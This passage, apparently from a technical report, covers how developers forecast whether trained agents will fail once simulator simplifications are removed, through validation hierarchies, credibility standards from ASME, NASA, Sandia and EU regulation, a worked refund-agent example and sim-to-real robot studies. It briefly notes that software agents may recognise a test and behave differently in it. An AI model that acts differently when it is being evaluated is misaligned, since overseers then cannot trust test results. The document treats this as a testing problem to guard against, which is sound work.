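The result also fails in some rare, finely tuned environments. The first assumption excludes braking, since each use of the brakes changes the vehicle's speed and position. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop this assumption, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* cites later work that extends the result to decisions like braking.

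The theorem is most useful for forecasting in its contrapositive form. If the training data isn't enough to work out what causes what, no training method can guarantee an agent that copes with every change. The theorem as stated doesn't cover CoinRun, but the game illustrates the point. When the coin is always at the end of the level, the agent's experience can't show whether reaching the coin or reaching the end earns the reward.

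The theorem doesn't show which change will make a particular agent fail. It also allows for agents that handle the changes they encounter without understanding them. A vehicle that always brakes early can cope with a delay even if it has learned nothing that corresponds to a brake line.

### Forecasting before and after training

Before training begins, developers can ask whether using a simplification would raise the score. Sliding lets a robot take shorter paths, so developers have good reason to expect some reliance on it and can predict what form that reliance will take, as they can with instant brakes. They can't predict how strong it will be, as the range from 0.07 to 0.36 in Habitat shows. With the coin, going right and going to the coin earn the same reward, so developers can only list both as behaviors the agent might learn and estimate how many training levels would distinguish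 them.

Testing one part of the agent can help show whether the agent will rely on a simplification before there is a complete policy. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) studied a robot finger that reaches for a cube or pushes it in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*. A neural network called the *encoder* first learns to compress each camera image into ten numbers. A policy then learns to act on those numbers and readings from the joints. The researchers trained 240 encoders and 11,520 policies, and the policies trained with cubes of four colours. They tested the policies with new colours and with a ball instead of a cube, and tried some of them on the real robot.

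They also gave each encoder a much simpler task, in which a small network had to work out facts such as the cube's position from the ten numbers, including for images unlike those it had trained on. Encoders that did well on this task reliably led to policies that coped better with the new conditions. Learning to reach for the cube took about 1,000 times as much computing as the simple task, so developers could use the simple task to choose an encoder with much less computing. The result concerns changes in the camera images, and a test of the encoder could not have revealed a policy that brakes too late.

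Developers can also look for warning signs in how trained policies behave. The Oxford research group OATML trained five agents on the same CoinRun levels and compared their estimates of future reward. Disagreement between the agents helped predict whether the character was about to die. It helped most when the agents had trained on only 10 levels and the danger was one step away, and less when they had trained on 200 levels or the danger was ten steps away. But developers can't use disagreement to detect a mistake that all the agents share, such as running past the coin.

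Removing the simplification and running the policy again is more direct, and it can be very quick. Kadian and colleagues needed 40.5 hours to test their policies on the real robot, but less than a minute to test them in the simulator with sliding off. The accuracy of the result depends on what replaces the simplification. When they added motion noise based on measurements of the real robot, the simulator's predictions became less accurate, probably because the noise model did not match the robot's behaviour in that room. Software agents may also recognise the test and behave differently in it.

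## Validation hierarchies: testing parts, subsystems and the whole

Developers could test the complete system in real conditions to check that whatever replaces a simplification is realistic, but they can rarely afford many such tests. Engineers who simulate missiles and reactors have the same problem, and they usually deal with it by using a *validation hierarchy*, a plan for testing single components, then subsystems, then the complete system.

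### How the tiers work

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics recommended this approach in its 1998 guide to simulating fluid flow. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) adopted it for solid structures in a 2006 guide. *An Overview of the ASME Guide for Verification and Validation* (Schwer, 2006) summarises that guide. ASME published a full version in 2019 as the *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics*.

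Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, describe the tiers using a hypersonic cruise missile:

- A *unit problem* contains one physical effect in a simple shape, such as smooth hypersonic flow over a plain body.
- A *benchmark case* combines a few effects in specially made hardware, such as hypersonic flow over a coating that wears away in the heat.
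- A *subsystem case* uses working hardware, such as the airframe's heat protection.
- The *complete system* is the missile.

At the bottom of the hierarchy, experimenters can measure every input the simulator needs, so a disagreement between simulation and experiment points to a fault in the model. At higher levels, they often have to guess some of the inputs, and a disagreement could come from those guesses. Higher-level experiments also cost more. Oberkampf and colleagues consider a proper validation experiment on a complete complex system extremely difficult or even impossible.

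A plan for the delivery vehicle might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Tier | What the developers measure | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Brake on a workbench | Delay and braking force | 5,000 presses |
| Vehicle on a test track | Stopping distance | 200 stops |
| Supervised delivery rounds | Overruns at customers' gates | 20 rounds |

The developers carry error upward by putting the range of results from one tier into the simulator and predicting the results of the next. Suppose the bench tests give a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a delay of between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds. The simulator then predicts that the vehicle will stop from 8 metres per second in 7.2 to 8.8 metres. If the vehicle takes 9.3 metres to stop on the track, at least half a metre comes from something the bench tests lacked, perhaps the tyres. The developers must find the cause or widen their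 predictions before they move on to delivery rounds.

The modellers should predict the track results before seeing them, as in a holdout test. According to Schwer, the ASME guide's reason is that people tend to tune a model to results they know.

A hierarchy can also reduce the work of ranking simplifications. *Exploitation of a Validation Hierarchy for Modeling and Simulation* (Shaw, Luckring and colleagues, 2023) combines the hierarchy with the PIRT, the nuclear engineers' ranking table. Once experts judge that an element matters little to the result, they skip everything below it in the hierarchy. If the vehicle's parcel-sorting arm has no effect on braking, nobody needs to rank the simplifications in the simulated arm's motors.

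### Validation domain and application domain

The *validation domain* is the set of conditions in which tests have shown satisfactory agreement between the model and reality. The *application domain* is the set of conditions in which people intend to use the model. *Interpolation* means predicting a case among the tested ones, and *extrapolation* means predicting a case outside them. If the track tests cover speeds from 2 to 10 metres per second and loads up to 100 kg, predicting a stop from 6 metres per second with 50 kg on board is interpolation, and predicting the same stop with 150 kg is extrapolation.

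Oberkampf and colleagues draw the two domains on a chart with an operating condition, such as speed, on the horizontal axis and system complexity on the vertical axis. On this chart, moving from a brake on a bench to a whole vehicle is an extrapolation even when the speed and load stay the same. A developer who has tested every component over its full range still has no tests at the whole vehicle's level of complexity.

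According to Oberkampf and colleagues, the validation domain covers the whole application domain in most engineering design. The two domains partly overlap for the crash behaviour of a new car structure or a probe entering another planet's atmosphere. For many systems whose failure would be catastrophic, they don't overlap because nobody can run closely related experiments. Oberkampf and colleagues know of no general mathematical method for measuring how far a new case of a complex process is from the tested cases.

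They also recommend some tests in conditions where the modellers expect the simulator to fail, to help locate the edge of the validation domain. For the vehicle, that could mean braking on wet leaves when the simulator models only tarmac. Accurately predicting where the simulator fails can be as useful as evidence that it works elsewhere.

### From good parts to a good whole

The inference from component tests to the complete system needs four premises:

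1. The simulator reproduces each part accurately in that part's tests.
2. In the complete system, each part meets only conditions that those tests covered.
3. The simulator includes every important way in which the parts affect one another.
4. Small errors in the parts stay small when the parts work together.

Oberkampf and colleagues acknowledge that the method "rests heavily on linear-system thinking", which roughly means treating the whole system's behaviour as the sum of its parts' behaviour. They expect the method to work somewhat less well when one part strongly changes how another behaves.

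Lower tests can miss such effects because they deliberately separate the parts. When the delivery vehicle brakes hard, its nose dips and its camera points at the ground, which neither a bench test of the brake nor a test of the camera on a tripod would reveal. Small errors can also combine into a large one. If the camera and the steering each add a tenth of a second of delay, the vehicle might tolerate either delay alone but weave from side to side with both, because each correction arrives after the vehicle has drifted the other way. Shaw and colleagues write that coupling between subsystems is a dominant source of uncertainty about complex systems, and that engineers commonly underestimate uncertainty about a model's structure.

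Testing only the complete system can miss faults, because errors in different parts can cancel. Suppose the real distance sensor reads 1 metre short, so the vehicle brakes 1 metre early, and the real brakes have a delay of 0.2 seconds. The simulator has neither fault. At 5 metres per second, the delay adds 1 metre to the stopping distance, and the vehicle stops where the simulator predicts. At 10 metres per second, the delay adds 2 metres, and the vehicle overruns by 1. If a technician repairs the sensor, the vehicle also overruns at 5 metres per second. Separate tests of the sensor and the brakes would have exposed both faults.

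Trained agents create a further difficulty that bridges don't have, because the policy determines the commands sent to every part of the vehicle. If engineers tested the brake with smooth presses lasting a second or more, but the policy has learned to pulse it ten times a second, the brake is operating outside its validation domain even though the road, load and weather are all familiar. Retraining can have the same effect without any change to the hardware. Developers can check for this by recording each new policy's commands and comparing them with those used in the component tests.

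### The motors of a walking robot

*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) describes one of the best-known successes of component testing in robotics. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained walking policies in simulation for an earlier version of ANYmal, the four-legged robot in Singh's audit. Each of the robot's joints contains a spring as well as a motor, so the turning force lags behind the command in a way that is hard to model with equations.

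The researchers moved the real robot's legs for less than four minutes and recorded the joints' motion and torque. They then trained a small neural network to predict the torque from each joint's recent position errors and speeds, and added it to an ordinary rigid-body simulator. The real robot walked using policies trained in this simulator. When it used a policy trained with ideal motors, which deliver any torque instantly, it shook its legs violently and fell. The researchers also spent more than a week tuning a hand-written model of the motors, without much success.

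The recorded movements came from a simple controller, so the trained policies could have pushed the joints into states that the network had never seen. Hwangbo and colleagues checked this by comparing the network's predictions with forces measured while the trained policies ran on the robot. The network's predictions were still much closer to the measured forces than those of the ideal motor model.

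This example suits a hierarchy unusually well because rigid-body mechanics is a reliable theory for combining the joints. The researchers could therefore concentrate on the one component that the theory didn't describe. Oliver and colleagues set a similar condition for predicting unmeasured quantities.

### Sandia's challenge problems

For a 2006 workshop, Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, set three problems to test how well engineers could predict a complete system's behavior from evidence about its parts and subsystems. Each problem included data at several tiers and required a prediction outside the tested conditions. *Overview of Sandia Validation Challenge Workshop* (Field, 2008) explains that the "measurements" came from secret computer models rather than physical experiments.

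In the thermal problem, the teams had to decide whether a device met a safety rule. The rule required the probability that the device's surface would exceed 900 °C after 1,000 seconds of heating to be below 1%. The teams received measurements of the material, results from heating tests on simple slabs, and results from a test closer to the intended use. The strongest heating in those tests was 3,000 watts per square metre, but the rule specified 3,500.

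The lowest tier already exposed a fault in the model, which assumed that the material's thermal conductivity was constant. Liu, Bayarri and colleagues (2006), in *A Bayesian Analysis of the Thermal Challenge Problem*, noticed that it changed with temperature. The model's equation was valid only for a constant value, so they couldn't simply substitute a varying one. Instead, they used only the measurements at 500 °C and above, which they hoped would be closer to the conditions in the rule.

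The model alone then gave a probability of 8% with the medium-sized data set and 6% with the larger one. Adding a Kennedy–O'Hagan discrepancy term changed these figures to 2% and 4%. The material varied so much between specimens that all four probabilities exceed the limit, even though the predicted temperatures centred on about 700 °C.

*Thermal challenge problem*, by Hills, Dowding and Swiler, reports that every approach predicted a violation of the rule, but that the estimated probabilities differed by a factor of about ten. This agreement doesn't show that the teams were right, because the organisers planned never to reveal the secret models. The problem was also easier than real engineering. According to Field, the organisers left out measurement error and strong interactions between different kinds of physics, and the teams could ignore numerical error.

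A later problem, which Hu (2014) sets out in *The 2014 Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Workshop*, produced much less agreement. A fictional company stores a "Mystery Liquid" under pressure in a large number of tanks. No tank has ever failed, but one has exceeded a safety specification during an inspection, and the company wants to know whether to replace the others. The teams received data from several tiers:

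- Technicians cut up the suspect tank and tested its metal.
- They pressurised two neighbouring tanks in a laboratory and measured how far the walls moved.
- They took similar measurements on four tanks in service, which held liquid under moderate pressure.

The teams had to predict the probability of failure at a higher load and find the conditions that would keep it below 0.1%. They also received a simulator with a written list of its simplifications. The simulator modelled only the cylindrical middle of the tank, without the end caps, and couldn't represent varying wall thickness. Hu describes the effects of these limitations on accuracy as unknown.

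Hu (2015), in *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop and the ASME VV&UQ Journal*, gives six groups' answers:

| Group | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| A | 0.75% |
| B | 0.68%, with high uncertainty |
| C | Between 0 and 0.34% |
| D | 0.00000000000005%, with 99% confidence |
| E | 0, with low confidence in the simulation |
| F | No answer, because the data were too poor |

All six groups had the same data, simulator and list of simplifications, yet the nonzero estimates from groups A and D differ by a factor of more than ten trillion. In another summary, *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop*, Hu reports that the participants split between replacing the tanks, keeping them and making no decision.

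*Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem* (Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues, 2016) helps to explain the spread. The data came from 6 of the company's 450 tanks. Failure depended on the stress in the walls, which nobody had measured at any tier. The metal's strength was measured at only ten places, all on the suspect tank. Each team had to fill these gaps with assumptions. Choudhary and colleagues treated what they didn't know as a range, without assuming that any value in it was more likely than another. They estimated the simulator's error where they had measurements and extended that estimate to the higher load. They found a failure probability of up to 0.34% and therefore called the tanks unsafe.

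Hu considers all six responses valid and writes that there is no "right" answer. The figures therefore measure how much competent teams can disagree, not how accurate the teams are. Schroeder, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Summary of the 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop*, found significant differences between the teams in every activity, from checking the code to quantifying uncertainty.

*The Sandia Fracture Challenge* reports a separate exercise in which thirteen teams predicted how metal would tear before seeing the test results. Their methods ranged from simple calculations to elaborate simulations that linked several scales, and their predictions varied widely. Oberkampf and colleagues had warned that, for processes such as fracture, a test at one tier usually supports only weak conclusions about another.

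None of these exercises shows that a hierarchy can reliably predict the failure rate of an untested system. There is better evidence that a hierarchy can be used to find the tier at which a prediction first goes wrong. The thermal data, for example, exposed the faulty assumption about conductivity before anyone had heated a complete device.

### A hierarchy for a customer-service agent

An online shop might use a software agent that reads customers' messages, looks up orders, checks the returns policy and issues refunds. If its developers trained it in a sandbox with reliable copies of the shop's tools and short, complete requests, they could test it in five tiers, each of which removes a simplification from the tier before.

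| Tier | What the developers measure | Simplification removed | What is still artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool call | Whether the agent picks the right tool and fills in its fields correctly | Tools that always respond as the sandbox copies do | Each call stands alone |
| Tool sequence | Whether the order and the refund are correct at the end | Calls that don't affect one another | The request is complete from the start |
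| Simulated customer | Whether the agent reaches the right result through conversation | A customer who never has to answer a question | A language model writes the customer's messages |
| Recruited human | The same result, plus misunderstandings | A customer who writes like a language model | The order is invented and no money is at stake |
| Live customer | Wrong refunds, complaints and repeat contacts | Role play without consequences | Only current customers and rules appear |

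At the lowest tier, the developers can send the same thousand harmless look-ups to the sandbox tool and the real one. Differences in the replies reveal errors in the sandbox, regardless of how the agent responds to them. The developers can then have the agent call the real tool in a protected test account to see whether those differences affect its performance.

Each result also gives a prediction for the next tier. Suppose a refund needs three calls and the agent gets each right 98% of the time. If mistakes are independent, the agent should complete 94% of sequences correctly. If it completes only 85%, the 9-point shortfall suggests that the calls interact. For example, the look-up tool may return dates with the month first while the refund tool expects the day first, even though both tools work correctly in separate tests.

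The developers can't treat the customer's behaviour as a fixed input in the same way, because a vague question from the agent produces a vague answer, which may lead to a wrong tool call later. They can run thousands of conversations with a simulated customer at low cost, but it may be more patient or better informed than the people who use the shop. Recruited people make real typing errors and get confused, but a person with an invented order has little reason to get angry, lie about a damaged parcel or give up halfway.

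The developers would start live testing with a small share of customer conversations and have staff approve every refund. Live tests can't replace the cheaper ones, because rare failures seldom appear in small samples. If conversations are independent, an agent that fails in 5% of them still has about an 8% chance of getting through fifty without a failure.

Results from the upper tiers can also improve the lower ones. If the developers retrain the agent to finish conversations faster, it may start guessing order numbers instead of asking for them. The original tool tests contain no guessed numbers, so their 98% no longer describes the agent's calls. The developers can collect the new calls from conversations with simulated or recruited customers and add them to the lowest tier. They have to do the same when the customers change, for instance in January, when many people want to return presents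 but have no order number.

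## Credibility assessment: how much evidence a use requires

A validation hierarchy helps developers decide which tests to run, but how much testing is enough depends on what they will use the results for. A braking simulator that is wrong by half a metre may be good enough for choosing which of two brake pads to try first on the test track, but not as the only evidence that the delivery vehicle will stop before it reaches a pedestrian.

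Engineers define a model's credibility relative to a stated use. In *Credibility is Everything*, the engineering association NAFEMS describes it as trust in the model's predictions for a particular context of use, supported by evidence from verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. A *credibility assessment* is a structured judgement of whether that evidence is enough for the use and its risks.

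### ASME's procedure for medical devices

ASME's 2018 procedure for such assessments, V&V 40 (now VVUQ 40), is meant for medical devices. For example, a manufacturer might simulate blood flow through an artificial heart valve to predict whether the valve will damage the blood or cause clots. The principle is that a model needs more credibility the more a decision relies on it and the worse a wrong decision would be (ASME, 2026).

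Applied to the delivery vehicle, the steps are:

1. *State the question of interest.* This is the decision that someone has to make, such as whether the vehicle may approach gates at up to 8 metres per second.
2. *Define the context of use.* This describes what the model will contribute to the answer. The simulator might predict stopping distances on wet tarmac, while track tests cover dry tarmac.
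3. *Assess the risk of relying on the model.* The risk combines the model's *influence*, meaning how much the decision depends on it compared with other evidence, with the *consequence* of a wrong decision. Both are high here, because there is no other evidence about wet roads and an overrun could injure someone.
4. *Set credibility goals.* The developers decide how rigorous the evidence must be on each of a list of factors, such as the model's equations and the control over test conditions.
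5. *Gather the evidence.* The developers plan the tests, explain why they are suitable, and run them.
6. *Compare the evidence with the goals.* The developers judge whether the model is credible enough for the use defined in step 2.

ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, a set of slides from the committee that drafted the procedure, shows how the goals work. A draft from February 2014 listed twelve factors and ranked the activities for each by rigour. The least rigorous way to compare simulated and measured results is to look at them side by side. The next is to calculate the differences, followed by allowing for uncertainty in either the model or the experiment, and then in both. Looking at the results side by side may be enough for choosing brake pads, but the question about wet roads needs the most rigorous comparison.

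If the developers can't meet a goal, they can change the context of use. For example, limiting the vehicle to 3 metres per second in the rain would make an error less harmful, so the simulator would need less credibility.

### NASA's standard and Sandia's maturity model

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009) grew out of reforms that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. NASA approved the current version, revision B, on 5 March 2024. The standard rates a model's influence from 1 to 5. Level 1, "negligible", applies when there are ample test data from the real system in its real environment. Level 5, "controlling", applies when there are no data from the real system or a similar one, and no results from other models.

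NASA scores eleven factors, five when developers release a model and six when someone uses it. The scores run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. Validation, for instance, has these levels:

- Level 1 requires a clearly stated problem and a suitable model on paper.
- Level 2 requires agreement with measurements from a similar system.
- Level 3 requires agreement with measurements from the real system in a representative environment. For the delivery vehicle, that could be the test track.
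- Level 4 requires agreement for every output, over the full range of real operating conditions.

A model must meet all the conditions for a level to get any credit for it. NASA also advises against combining the scores, because the factors are largely independent and excellent management can't make up for missing validation.

Sandia's Predictive Capability Maturity Model, by Oberkampf and others, has six dimensions. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026), in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, describe it as a quick way to find a model's strengths and weaknesses, but say it mainly suits three-dimensional models.

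| Subject | NASA's factors | Sandia's dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifications | Use assessment | Geometric fidelity; physics and material fidelity |
| Correct calculation | Verification | Code verification; solution verification |
| Agreement with reality | Validation | Validation |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | Uncertainty characterisation; robustness of results | One dimension for both |
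| Origin of the data | Data pedigree; input pedigree | None |
| Review and management | Two factors for each | None |

NASA's use assessment is the most relevant of these for forecasting failures. It compares what a model excludes and assumes with what the proposed use needs, and a developer would make the same comparison to check which simplifications deployment will violate. Neither framework has a factor for whether a trained policy relies on a simplification. NASA's robustness factor comes closest, because it covers how much the results change when someone varies the model's parameters, but a simulator that leaves out brake delay has no delay parameter to vary.

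### Rules for virtual tests of automated vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, in force since September 2022, makes credibility assessment a legal requirement for the approval of fully automated vehicles. The assessment covers the "virtual toolchain", the simulation tools that a manufacturer uses to validate the driving system. Barbedienne and colleagues report that the rules address the team's experience, the evidence and the traceability of the documentation, but they find the regulation general and qualitative.

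A manufacturer can't get approval through simulation alone. The European Commission requires the approval authority to review the credibility assessment and to conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. In one, the vehicle must keep its lane for at least five minutes. In others, it must avoid a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature. The manufacturer must also show that the vehicle is safe in untested conditions that may occur in use, so the simulator's credibility matters most there.

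The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules, effective 24 March 2026. It adds requirements for automated valet parking, as a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 vehicles per type per year for that use. It does not change the part on virtual toolchains.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules also apply in many countries outside Europe, has moved more slowly. In July 2024, *Draft provisions for virtual testing credibility assessment* proposed turning UNECE's earlier safety guidelines into rules on manufacturers' virtual tests. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated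 driving systems* (AutoTechInsight) reports that the framework requires credible test methods, including simulation, track tests and real-world tests.

As of early December 2026, the regulation is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation, provisionally No. 185, will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. A *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules, was still a draft in the spring, with a revision due in September. An existing United Nations regulation on systems that assist a human driver has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

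These toolchain rules concern the simulators that manufacturers use to validate a driving system. A manufacturer could train the system in a much cruder simulator and validate it in a credible one.

### An example: the refund agent

The following assessment is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. It applies ASME's steps to the online shop's customer-service agent.

The **question of interest** is whether the shop should let the agent issue refunds of up to €50 without staff approval. The shop pays 2,000 such refunds a week, averaging €30, and will accept mistakes in up to 1% of them.

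**Context of use.** The developers will estimate the error rate from tests in the sandbox where the agent trained. In 10,000 sandbox conversations, 0.5% of refunds were wrong.

One way to judge a model's **influence**, from the template *Context of Use Table*, is to ask how the decision might change without the model. The agent has never handled a live refund, so without the sandbox the shop would have no basis for a decision. The sandbox's influence is therefore high.

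**Consequence** is medium. One mistake costs about €30, and staff can often correct it, but the agent could repeat the same mistake for days before anyone notices.

To meet the credibility goal, the developers need a record of how often real use violates each listed simplification and a test of the agent in an environment without that simplification.

| Simplification | Real use | Agent without the simplification | Added error |
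|---|---|---|---|
| The refund tool always replies | Server logs show that 0.4% of calls time out | Pays twice after 30% of time-outs | 0.12 points |
| Customers always give an order number | 30% of last year's messages had none | Wrong in 2% of these cases instead of 0.5% | 0.45 points |
| The returns policy never changes | It changes about four times a year | Not tested | Unknown |
| Customers tell the truth | Staff guess that 1–3% don't | Tested only with lies that a language model invented | Unknown |

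The sandbox result of 0.5% is well within the shop's limit, but adding the two measured effects raises the estimate to 1.07%, which is over the limit. The developers can make the refund tool reject a second payment for the same order, which lowers the estimate to 0.95%. That leaves room for only one more wrong refund a week, and the effects of two simplifications are still unmeasured. Adding the effects together is also accurate only if they don't interact.

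The developers decide not to let the agent issue refunds alone yet. They narrow the context of use so that the agent proposes refunds and staff approve each one. This reduces the sandbox's influence, because a person checks every payment. It also produces the missing evidence.

The shop still has to decide how much of this evidence it needs. If staff find no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen proposals, the developers can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. But an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no mistakes in 300 refunds. If staff check a full week's 2,000 refunds instead, the developers can reach the same conclusion with up to 12 mistakes, and that agent would pass about four times in five. Both calculations assume that mistakes are independent and that staff notice them. If the returns policy doesn't change during the week, that row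 of the table will also remain untested.

### Objections and replies

A maturity score is not an estimate of error. ESRD argues in *Trustworthiness in Simulation* that the ASME and NASA standards assess whether engineers carried out appropriate checks, while a decision-maker needs to know how accurate the prediction is. ESRD sells simulation software, but the refund example supports its argument. Level 3 on NASA's robustness scale requires knowing the effects of "many" of a model's parameters, meaning 20% to 50%, and testing some combinations. The developers measured the effects of two of the four simplifications but tested no combinations, so the sandbox scores at most 2. Nobody could work out an error rate of 1.07% from that score. NASA's standard also requires analysts to report the uncertainty of their results, so ESRD's objection is strongest against people who look only at the scores.

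Barbedienne and colleagues point out that combining credible component models doesn't necessarily produce a credible simulation. They examined five frameworks, including NASA's, Sandia's and the European regulation, and found no systematic method in any of them for judging a combination of models.

They suggest asking how much each part's error affects the result the decision depends on. One technique they review, the *Morris method*, starts from a random combination of settings, changes one setting at a time, and records how the output changes. The analyst repeats this from several starting points. If a setting has a large effect from some starting points and a small one from others, it may interact with the other settings, though the method can't measure the interaction precisely. With p settings and r starting points, the method takes r(p + 1) runs. Testing the refund sandbox's four simplifications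 from ten starting points would take 50 runs, each with enough conversations to measure an error rate. The method measures the effects of individual settings, while an engineer may want to know the effect of a whole component model.

In a handbook on applying its standard, NASA (2026) recommends assessing linked models one by one and then together. That answers the objection in principle, but Barbedienne and colleagues point out that test data for the whole system are often unavailable, especially early in a design.

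Paperwork can also take the place of testing. Barbedienne and colleagues write that the frameworks rely largely on what model builders report about their own work, with few ways to check it. They consider this a significant weakness when the model comes from an outside supplier, as many sandboxes do. A guide for software engineers at NASA notes that several requirements in an earlier version of the standard demanded only documentation, so an engineer who had done nothing could comply with them by recording that fact.

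Such an admission is still useful because it shows the reader where evidence is missing. Having outsiders repeat the work is a better protection. NASA gives its top score for technical review only if independent reviewers reproduce the validation results, and the European rules require the authority to be present at physical tests.

The most important objection to applying these standards to trained agents is that engineers wrote them for models that people consult, whereas a training environment also shapes the agent. If the refund tool always replied during training, the agent may never have learned to check whether a payment went through, and a test in the same sandbox can't reveal this. The result is a *false clearance*, a pass in the test environment for behaviour that then fails in deployment. A similar problem arises when engineers use simulators to optimise designs, because the process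 can favour designs that benefit from the simulator's errors.

Developers can adapt the procedure by writing separate contexts of use for training and testing. A crude sandbox may be adequate for training if they test the agent in a more realistic one. They also need to retest the agent after retraining it, though the refund table's column on real use remains valid.

### Standards for machine learning and AI agents

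As of December 2026, neither ASME nor any AI evaluation body appears to have published an equivalent standard for agents' training environments. ASME's machine-learning subcommittee, VVUQ 70, planned to meet in May 2026, but ASME listed no machine-learning standard among its publications that March.

*Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, by the subcommittee's chair, Kaizer, proposes a framework for machine-learning models that predict physical values, so a refund agent would be outside its scope. Kaizer criticises most existing frameworks for relying on experts' past experience, which may not help them recognise new kinds of error. Kaizer's framework instead starts from axioms that must be true of any credible model, and an assessor checks whether the evidence supports each one.

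NASA's 2026 handbook extends its standard to AI models that predict how a real system will respond. NASA asks for evidence that the training data include abnormal as well as normal conditions, and for checks on coincidental patterns in the data. It also warns that data can be "too clean", leaving the model unable to handle noisy real inputs. The same checks would be sensible for the refund sandbox, where tools never fail and customers never forget their order numbers. But NASA considers the standard less applicable to AI that isn't predicting a real system's response, such as chatbots.

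In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance with a seven-step credibility framework for AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs. As the law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*, the framework assesses an AI model's output by its context of use and its risk, much as ASME does. In science more widely, *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) finds that good modelling practice has lagged behind the use of machine learning.

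Organisations that evaluate AI have concentrated on matters other than how much evidence a use requires. In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), these cover access to models, payments that depend on the outcome, and when evaluators should withdraw over a conflict of interest. An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still test a refund agent in a sandbox whose tools never time out.

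## Evidence from robots

Robotics has plenty of evidence on how well simulators predict real performance, because researchers can run the same policy in a simulator and on a real machine and count the successes in both. Recent results suggest that simulators rank policies much better than they predict success rates. The accuracy of the rankings still depends on the task and on how much the policies differ in skill.

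Most of the policies in these studies are *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that move a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the marker in the cup". They learned mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, which gives them less opportunity to exploit a simulator's errors than reinforcement learning would. Developers who use reinforcement learning may therefore see worse agreement, as in Singh's audit of the simulator for ANYmal D.

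### Three measures of agreement

In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested three policies on the Store Marker task, on a real robot arm and in a simulated copy of the scene.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Simulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60% | 20% | 40 points too low |
| π0 | 48% | 4% | 44 points too low |
| GR00T N1.6 | 32% | 0% | 32 points too low |

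The simulation ranks the models correctly, but every success rate is badly wrong. GR00T N1.6 succeeds in about a third of real trials but appears unable to do the task at all in simulation.

*Pearson correlation* measures how close the results lie to a straight line when one plots simulated success x against real success y:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect falling line. For these three policies, r = 272/√(224 × 394.7) = 0.915.

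*Rank correlation* (Spearman's ρ) applies the same formula to the policies' ranks (first, second and third) instead of their success rates. Here it is exactly 1.

*Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) also reflects how much each ranking mistake matters. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success between that policy and any other that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all the policies. It is 0 here because the order is right. If the simulator had swapped the top two policies, which really differ by 12 points, the MMRV would be (12 + 12 + 0)/3 = 8 points, usually written 0.08. Swapping the bottom two, which differ by 16 points, would give 0.107, although the rank correlation would be 0.5 after either swap.

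None of these measures detects a constant error, so a simulator that halved every policy's success rate would get a perfect score on all three. A perfect ranking of three policies is also weak evidence, since a random ranking is right one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five policies.

### Three simulators and five policies

In June 2026, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compared three simulators, SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM, with a real robot arm. The researchers tested five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, such as picking up objects and opening things. They varied the appearance of the scene, the layout of the objects and the wording of the instruction, and they also replaced the objects with ones the models had not seen. They ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones.

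The rank correlations between simulated and real results were:

| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | Unseen objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The averages hide large differences between kinds of change. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies was perfect when the wording changed but useless when the appearance changed. The simulators were more alike in picking out the best policy. According to the published rankings, VLA-Arena and REALM each ranked the best real-world policy first for three of the four kinds of change, and SIMPLER did so for two of three.

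The researchers also asked which changes did the most damage. They defined a policy's *sensitivity* to a change as

(best success rate − success rate under this change) / (best success rate − worst success rate),

where "best" and "worst" refer to the same policy's results across the different kinds of change. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of trials with new wording, 50% with new layouts and 30% with unseen objects. Its sensitivities are then 0, 0.5 and 1. These were the averages over the five policies:

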